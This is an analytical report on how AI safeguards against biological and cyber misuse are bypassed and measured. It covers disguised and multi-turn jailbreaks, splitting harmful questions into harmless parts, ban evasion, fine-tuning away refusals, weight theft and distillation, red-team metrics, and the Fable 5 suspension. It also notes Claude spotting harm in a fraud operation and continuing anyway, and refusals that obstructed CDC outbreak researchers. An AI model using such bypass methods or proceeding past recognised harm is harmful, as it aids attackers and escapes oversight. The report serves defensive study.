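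A disguised request keeps its harmful purpose but doesn't look like the examples that the safeguards learned from. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave biology tasks, some containing a concealed threat and others routine research, to 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The models missed many of the concealed threats and refused a significant share of the routine work. Refusals followed the wording of a request more closely than the biology behind it, so a model could refuse a harmless task with alarming keywords and miss a hazard in an accompanying data file.

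This suggests that adding more forbidden words would make the safeguards stricter but not much better. *BioSecBench-Refusal* predicts that developers will move from screening words to using models that reason about the biology. Such safeguards would be harder to bypass by rewording a request, but they would need about as much scientific expertise as the attacker.

In gradual steering, each message goes only slightly further than the one before, so the next request seems like a natural continuation of the conversation. A classifier that scores only the latest message misses this. One that scores the whole conversation has a better chance of catching it, but still has to identify the point at which a legitimate discussion became dangerous. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco used this method to get past the safeguards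 of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. OpenAI's internal testing had reportedly found by 2024 that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. Neither account indicates how much the answers would have helped someone carry out an attack.

A false claim of authorisation changes who seems to be making a request, but not the request itself. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks, and those testers need much the same help as a criminal would. The model has only the user's word to tell them apart. Accepting every claim would let anyone get this help by lying, while rejecting every claim would make the model useless to the people who defend networks.

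A whole product can also give a model a false setting. In one fraud that Anthropic uncovered, Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the app's customers thought they were talking to people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure.

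Developers can fix particular weaknesses by training models on the attacks they find, but attackers can still discover new disguises. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. A single serious gap can also disrupt a product launch. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Anthropic cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 after researchers found a way past its guardrails and the US government restricted its export.

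### Splitting harmful work into harmless parts

Someone who wants a remote job under a fake identity needs a cover letter and good answers to interview questions. Thousands of honest applicants ask for the same help every day, so no single request gives a model a reason to refuse. The fraud comes only from using the cover letter and answers together under the fake identity.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a test of this problem. A stateful defence takes account of a user's earlier requests. Existing tests were of little use because weak models could already do many of the tasks and models with safeguards often didn't refuse them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, so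 there were too few refusals to measure how well an attack evades them.

The new questions therefore had to meet three requirements. Weak models must do no better than guessing on them, since otherwise an attacker wouldn't need the strong model. Strong models with safeguards must refuse to answer them, or there would be nothing to circumvent. A strong model without safeguards must be able to answer them, or every attack would look like a failure.

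Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, which it did with little resistance. They discarded the questions on which three strong models disagreed about the answer, leaving 4,042 of 4,800. Claude refused 1,227 of these. When they removed the refused questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. Much weaker models therefore correctly answered most of the questions that Claude refused, although some of those answers will have been lucky guesses.

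The simulated attacker has a weak model that answers everything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. It puts harmless-looking parts of a question to the strong model and leaves the weak one to combine the answers. For a set of tasks $T$, uplift is the share that the attack gets right minus the share that the weak model gets right alone:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

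The researchers compared their best version of splitting with four other kinds of bypass on the 50 biology questions. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of the other bypasses | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
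| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so most of the differences between the last two columns amount to only one or a few questions. The exception is GPT-5, which had the strongest defences against the other methods. Splitting worked more than twice as well on it as the best of those methods. It answered 48% of the parts but only about 1% of the original questions. Splitting questions that a model was already willing to answer produced worse results than asking directly, so the gain came from getting around refusals rather than from extra computing effort.

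GPT-5's rise from 1% to 51% is larger than its uplift because refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses every question scores lower than someone who guesses. The original WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-5's uplift is roughly 26 points.

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark doesn't show that the attacker gained anything over the best open-weight models of 2025. Three strong models had to agree on every answer, and the agreed answer counts as the correct one. Two of the three were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which anyone can download, so by construction these two models could already answer all 50 questions. The benchmark does show that splitting can extract what a guarded model refuses to provide.

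### Why judging each request alone misses the pattern

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognise the parts of a refused question. They used Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect unsafe content, and measured how often it scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on conventional jailbreak attempts and 0.60 on the split requests. Training it on examples of these exact attacks, which real defenders seldom have, raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

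The parts of a harmful project are hard to detect individually, but a user's history can help. Suppose one user in 100,000 is pursuing a harmful project that requires answers to several questions, each of which 5% of ordinary users also ask. Asking one of them makes a user 20 times as likely to be pursuing the project, but the probability is still only about 1 in 5,000. If the questions are independent of each other, asking four of them multiplies the odds by 20⁴ = 160,000, which raises the probability to about 62%. A classifier that scores each request separately discards nearly all of this information.

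However, real questions are not independent. A virologist with a legitimate project might ask all four for the same reason as the attacker. The history then shows that the user is working on viruses, but it is little evidence of the work's purpose.

Brown and colleagues propose a defence that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and has a second model judge them together. The detection score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large language model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller specialised classifier, so a record of past requests is of limited use without a judge that can interpret it. False alarms also increased sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity. The defence adds fairly little overhead, since it needs only a short record and one extra check, but it depends on the developer being able to trace all the requests to one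 person.

### Evading bans

That assumption is often wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform mentioned above, after its classifier blocked a request related to research on making a virus more transmissible. According to Anthropic, the operator was back within days and also began sending biology requests to other companies' models, which were more permissive. A user banned by one developer can still use its competitors' models, so developers have to share what they find, as Anthropic says it did.

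Resold access causes a different problem because one account's record combines requests from several people. One account in the same report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer's suspicious requests may go unnoticed among everyone else's, or the requests of several innocent customers may add up to a pattern that none of them intended. In other cases, one person spreads requests over many accounts, so no single account's record shows them all.

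Attackers who use stolen credentials also bypass identity checks, because the legitimate owner has already passed them. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group. This makes sense when an operator can replace accounts faster than reviewers can close them, but a mistaken attribution would affect many users at once.

Safeguards can also shift misuse to weaker models. Anthropic describes a researcher who worked for weeks on bird flu viruses that might adapt to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class of models, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the classifiers on its stronger models drove the researcher away. The researcher may have chosen cheaper models for other reasons, but if Anthropic is right, the safeguards reduced the quality of the help without stopping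 the project.

### What stricter filtering costs

A developer can catch more harmful requests by lowering the score at which a classifier blocks. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them want to cause harm. If the classifier detects 90% of the harmful users and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it stops nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If a stricter setting catches all ten but wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it stops one more attacker and about 40,000 more innocent people. This might be worth it for a harm as large as a pandemic, but the people wrongly blocked are those most likely to be working on vaccines and outbreaks.

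Digital Trends, citing the Journal's investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. It doesn't say how long the obstruction lasted or whether it affected the response. The case shows that restrictions can interfere when health workers' questions are most urgent, while a pathogen is spreading. According to the same investigation, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug developers rely on the models.

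It is unclear whether stricter safeguards have to hinder legitimate research this much. *BioTIER* (2026) compared how 52 models responded to dangerous and harmless biology questions. The rate at which models complied with the dangerous questions varied by over 90 percentage points, yet most models answered the large majority of the harmless ones. The paper concluded that developers can increase refusals in high-risk areas without blocking biology more widely. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that safeguards do hinder legitimate research, and that developers differ greatly in how much of this they accept.

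The two results are compatible if they concern different kinds of request. A small set of topics may be dangerous enough to block for nearly everyone, and a precise classifier can do that without blocking the rest of biology. But it can't tell apart users who make the same request with different intentions.

Anthropic reports that two researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, with largely therapeutic aims, in state-supported programmes. The same work could have produced harmful compounds. The classifier let most of it through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both permit the benefits of such work and prevent the harm, and that only trusted-access programmes can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities.

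That would help researchers at a government health agency, whom a developer can identify fairly easily. It would be less helpful to a student, a small company or a scientist in a country the developer doesn't serve. The developer would also have to decide which institutions are legitimate, and in the cases above the institutions were real and the research was partly civilian. By verifying identities, Anthropic would have learned who the users were, but not what they would do with the results.

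### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers disappear when a developer releases a model's parameters. Users can run the model on hardware they choose, so the developer cannot classify their requests, review their conversations or close their accounts. A downstream company may add its own classifiers for its customers, but someone who wants to misuse the model can run it without them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can remove the file from its website but cannot recall the copies people already have.

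Refusal training is built into an open-weight model, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training can undo it quickly, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples. It also warns that modest retraining may restore specific knowledge that developers tried to erase after training, a method called "unlearning". Refusals in tests of an open-weight model are therefore weak evidence about what a determined user can get from it.

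Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how capable an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have raised biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

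OpenAI's test, in which it trained the model as an attacker might, is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal test because OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail. The conclusion still depends on OpenAI having trained the model at least as well as a future attacker could. A release is permanent, and training methods and software tools improve, so a risk estimate that was correct in 2025 can become too low even if the model doesn't change. The comparison with other open-weight models also leaves out the cumulative effect of many releases that each add a little risk.

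Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models given protections after training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

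It is easier to see why filtering training data works for facts than for general skills. A model trained only to refuse still contains the specialised knowledge that a model never exposed to it would have to learn. But much of what a cyberattacker needs is ordinary programming ability, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product. The Frontier Model Forum raises a related problem in biology, where the same data may support both vaccine research and weapons, and a model might combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful.

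The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against a user who doesn't have the relevant documents and wouldn't know where to find them. The models in the study were also small, and a larger one may be better at inferring the information that was filtered out.

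Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models can be useful. Suppose the best downloadable model reaches a certain ability nine months after the best hosted one. Safeguards on the hosted model can then delay unrestricted access to that ability by at most nine months. This delay may be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or improve screening of DNA orders. After that, attackers can get the same ability from the downloadable model, so the danger no longer depends on the hosted model's safeguards.

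### Stolen parameters

Someone who steals a hosted model's parameters gets much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but with a more capable model and before the public has anything comparable. The copy's refusal training gives little protection, for the reasons above. Preventing theft depends on the developer's computer security, including its control over employees and suppliers, which jailbreak testing does not measure.

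RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to steal a model's parameters and describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. These levels matter because the likely thieves are different from the novices whom most biological safeguards are designed to stop. An amateur probably couldn't steal a frontier model and might not have the hardware to run one, while a state could do both but might have less need of the model's help. The risk broadens if the thief publishes or sells the copy, because the theft then has the same effect as an unapproved open release.

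### Copying abilities through mass querying

Someone can also reproduce part of a model's ability without taking its parameters. In distillation, a "student" model learns from many answers produced by a more capable "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation bypasses safeguards when a company collects answers from another developer's model without permission and uses them to train a model that lacks the original's protections.

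Anthropic says it has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another group. Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges over the same period to Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Anthropic made these attributions itself and says it has high confidence in them, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

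The exchanges mostly concerned programming, reasoning and tool use, which safeguards against weapons aren't meant to block. Yet Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most tasks, but the company doesn't give results that would let outsiders judge the size of the gain. As in the splitting problem, each exchange is harmless and the risk comes from combining them. Distillation combines them into a new model, and its developer decides whether to give it any safeguards. Several of the companies that Anthropic names also publish their models' parameters, so abilities copied this way could end up in a model that anyone can download.

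Safeguards on particular subjects still had some effect. Zhipu, another of the seven laboratories, tried to collect Claude Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity and gave up after the model's protections spoiled the results, according to Anthropic. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which only approved users can access.

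Anthropic has added classifiers to its generally available models to detect large-scale extraction, and Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, where it used to show more of the original. The summary gives a student model trained on Claude's outputs less to learn from, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to check how Claude reached an answer.

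## Measuring the strength of safeguards and the severity of a bypass

A developer that relies on safeguards needs to know how much effort it takes to bypass them and how much harm a bypass makes possible. These don't always correspond. One safeguard might fail at the first clever rewording but release only answers that are already in textbooks, while another might resist specialists for weeks and then fail completely. Evaluators have rough measures of effort, but they have only competing proposals for measuring severity and no agreed scale.

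### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and was then called the AI Safety Institute, proposed a five-step procedure in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve. For example, if its usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

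The developer then lists its safeguards. Some stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some limit who gets access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. The procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model's parameters. In the third step the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement, and in the fourth it plans regular reassessments, because a safeguard that was strong enough at release may fail against a new jailbreak. Finally it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence and to criticise the final justification, which developers could publish with sensitive details removed.

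A developer that writes the requirement after seeing the results can choose one that its safeguards already meet. But AISI lets the developer decide how strong the safeguards must be, and nobody can literally satisfy a requirement to "prevent" misuse. By the end of 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A testable requirement would need to include a quantity, for instance that a novice with $30,000 and three months can't get usable answers to every step of a given misuse pathway.

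AISI accepts several kinds of evidence, each of which misses different things. Running a stored set of harmful requests takes little effort and is easy to repeat, so it is good for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but it covers only attacks already written down. Automated attacks can explore more variations. Human red teams can change their approach when they see how the system responds, as a real attacker would. Testing one safeguard by itself helps the developer find the weak layer, but it doesn't replace testing all of them together.

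### Choosing, paying and equipping a red team

A red team's failure to bypass safeguards is reassuring only if the team is at least as capable as the attackers the safeguards are required to stop. The team needs to be able to jailbreak a model and to judge whether its answers about, for example, viruses are correct. Few people have both skills, so it helps to use several groups. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

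OpenAI automated part of its search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip. An automated search can still miss a type of attack that its designers didn't think of.

How testers are paid affects how hard they try to bypass safeguards. Testers on an hourly wage earn the same whether or not they succeed, so they have little financial reason to persist once the obvious ideas fail. A bounty that pays only for a working jailbreak gives people a reason to keep trying, but skilled people may stay away if success looks unlikely or the terms are poor. So a developer that receives no valid submissions can't tell whether its safeguards are strong or its reward is too small.

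Test results depend on the testers' access to accounts as much as on their time. If the developer exempts testers from bans, they can keep trying after repeated failures, while a real attacker would have to keep finding new accounts. The safeguards then look weaker than they are. If testers lose their accounts and have no budget for replacements, the safeguards look stronger than they would against someone who buys stolen credentials. A test report should therefore describe the testers' access along with their results.

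### Grading answers against the unprotected model

A model that has been tricked past a refusal may still answer vaguely or wrongly. To measure how much of the model's capability a bypass recovers, graders can give the same tasks to the pre-mitigation ("helpful-only") version and compare the two sets of answers, ideally without knowing which version produced which. Another language model can do some of this grading cheaply, but experts are better able to catch answers that are fluent but wrong.

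Suppose the unprotected model completes 80% of a set of harmless proxy tasks, the jailbroken model completes 60%, and the best open-weight model completes 50%. The jailbreak has recovered three quarters of the unprotected model's ability (60/80), but only a third of its advantage over the open-weight model, which an attacker could use instead ((60 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 1/3). A tester who counted every non-refusal as a success might have reported a success rate of 100%.

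This comparison is especially important for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its cybersecurity classifiers pass requests they detect as risky to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A helpful reply may therefore have come from the weaker model. The natural reference is Claude Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards. A bypass has defeated the safeguards if it raises Fable 5's scores to those of Mythos 5, but it has added little capability if the resulting work is only at the level of Opus 4.8.

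### Why an attack success rate is not a risk

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a tester gets a prohibited answer. Suppose a misuse pathway needs 20 answers and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker gets one try at each answer, the chance of obtaining all 20 is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$$

With up to three independent tries at each, the chance of getting any one answer rises to $1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%$, and the chance of getting all of them to

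$$0.992^{20} \approx 85\%$$

The success rate is 80% in both cases, yet one attacker almost certainly fails and the other probably succeeds.

The 85% figure is correct only if every retry has the same independent chance of working. If the method always works on 80% of questions and never on the rest, the average rate is still 80%, but retrying doesn't help and the chance of getting all 20 answers stays at about 1.2%. The attacker also has to recognise a bad answer to know when to try again, which is hardest for a novice. Failed attempts can also attract attention. If each one carries a 10% risk of a ban that ends the project, the chance of success falls from 85% to about 54%.

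An attacker who bypasses the safeguards in 20 out of 20 attempts may still learn nothing they couldn't find in a library. A success rate can inform an estimate of risk only when combined with the number of answers the attacker needs, the retries available, the chance of detection and the value of the answers.

### Cisco's tests

*Proprietary Problems*, by Conley and Chang of Cisco (2026), objects to the common practice of measuring attack success with single prompts. Their team ran single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a customer who chose a model by its single-prompt score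 could pick one that is highly vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

An attacker who could hold ten independent conversations would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, even at the lowest multi-turn success rate of 7.9%. A rate of 88.3%, however, is alarming only if the answers would help someone do serious harm.

That study came out in May 2026. In the Cisco tests that the Wall Street Journal reported in July, testers asked for information about biological weapons and got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that no model resisted completely. The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%. This matches the top of the range in the May study, so it probably describes the worst of those 15 models and shouldn't be read as the success rate of the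 biological tests.

The July result is good evidence that short, simple bypasses exist for three of the most widely used chatbots. It doesn't show how often the method works, whether it would yield a full sequence of correct answers, or how those answers compare with a textbook or an unprotected model. To learn that, researchers would need to repeat the conversations many times and have experts grade the answers against a control.

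### What it means to find no universal jailbreak

Developers often report that testers found no universal jailbreak. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

If 300 attempts to bypass a safeguard all fail, the result rules out a success rate above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not a rate just below that. At a 1% rate, a thousand attackers making one attempt each would still succeed about ten times.

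This calculation overstates the strength of the safeguards because attackers' attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, combine ideas and tell each other what works. A thousand attempts with the same idea are close to a single trial, and once one person finds a reliable method, everyone who hears of it can have a success rate near 100%.

Evidence from failed jailbreak attempts can quickly lose its value. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak against its defences, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If the attempts are treated as independent trials, this would put the success rate below about 0.0015%. The following month, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended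 systems. The earlier attempts could show little about this technique because none of them had used it.

A safeguard test is more informative when it states how hard the testers looked for a jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

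The price can be compared with a particular attacker's budget. Clymer and colleagues' novice may have nearly $30,000 to spend, so resisting attacks that cost up to $14,000 doesn't show that the safeguards would stop every such person. The result also covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran. Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two statements are compatible, but "none found" would be badly misleading on its own.

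### How long AISI takes to find a way in

AISI uses the time its researchers need to bypass a safeguard as a measure of its strength. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier model in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the later one, roughly forty times as long.

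| What AISI attacked | When reported | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | December 2025 | About 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | December 2025 | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | December 2025 | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, malicious cyber requests | April 2026 | 6 hours |
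| Claude Fable 5, single exchanges | June 2026 | "Within hours" |
| Claude Fable 5, longer work as an agent | June 2026 | "Within days" |

The GPT-5.5 result is AISI's newest precise figure for a universal jailbreak, based on its blog through 26 October 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test, including multi-step agent tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The times for Fable 5 come from Anthropic, as reported by CNAS, which doesn't call that jailbreak universal. Anthropic says no tester found a universal one.

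Much of the variation comes from where developers put their effort. Davies attributes the gap between biology and other subjects to companies' decisions to protect biology in particular. He also found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Uneven protection helps explain how a company can truthfully describe strong safeguards while people post embarrassing outputs from the same model within hours.

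Davies calls time a rough metric. A team that has done little else for two years might break a model in six hours, while a beginner could need months, or only minutes if they find the finished method online. The team also improves and gets better tools between tests, so if this year's model takes as long to break as last year's, its safeguards are probably stronger.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

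Time to a bypass leaves open how bad the bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale for this after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

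- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It scores highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and lower if an expert has to pick out the few good outputs from many bad ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
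- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. This exception is sensible because a technique that unlocks nothing new is harmless, but adding the scores could still rate it as serious if it is well known and works every time.

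The total sets a minimum for the final level, which assessors may raise if they think the formula understates the danger. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The rule stops a company from lowering the level after the total is calculated, but the company can still get a lower level by choosing low scores on the axes.

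Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same finding today would add nothing over that baseline, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because the later rating is a new assessment.

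Scoring Log4Shell at zero today makes sense because defenders have the scanners too. A falling score would be less reassuring if the baseline had shifted because another developer released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Each company could then excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to the others.

CNAS proposes different axes for the US government to use. Its "universality" and "unlocks" roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long agentic task. Depth matters for cyberattacks because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less dangerous than one that keeps working for hundreds of steps.

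Anthropic still called the scale an early draft in late November 2026, but it had already begun to use the scale's terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This statement is weaker than the one about Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak could still fall short of critical. It also doesn't rule out a jailbreak at the high level.

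### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The Trump administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. By Thursday, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's protections, and the company had taken its concerns to senior officials. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express article drawing on several American outlets, adds that the government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon said governments often consult it about security and declined to discuss the details.

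Accounts of the next 24 hours conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly all of it trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model.

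Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so the government's reasons are known mainly from officials' remarks to journalists. Officials described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon's prompts had reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal information related to cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, and CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken it. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China might already have used the same method, though the basis for their suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China. CNAS also says the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

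There is a reasonable argument for caution. Anthropic had said that an earlier Mythos model could cause serious damage in the wrong hands, and Fable 5's safeguards kept comparable abilities from the public. On 12 June officials couldn't know how many of those abilities the bypass method could unlock, so it was worrying even if the first results were trivial.

In a statement that evening, Anthropic argued that the results were trivial. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a product over one would halt almost all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

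Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) discloses that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement didn't mention. Anthropic then repeated the work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

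Anthropic explains the breach by pointing to its safety margin: its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. Anthropic says Amazon's method got through only requests that fell within the margin, not the dangerous ones. That explanation fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code. When Anthropic later published a list of what the classifiers should stop, it classed exploit development as high-risk and said it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code may have been too simple to matter, but it was a kind of output the safeguards were meant to stop.

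The comparison with weaker models is the strongest evidence on Anthropic's side, but it comes only from Anthropic, as do the descriptions of the flaws as minor and the method as narrow. The comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little, but it covers only those outputs. Showing that the method itself was harmless would require testing it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be valuable independent support if CAISI published it, but it too has reached the public through Anthropic.

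Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It adds that the remaining answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but he did not say that the original concern had been mistaken.

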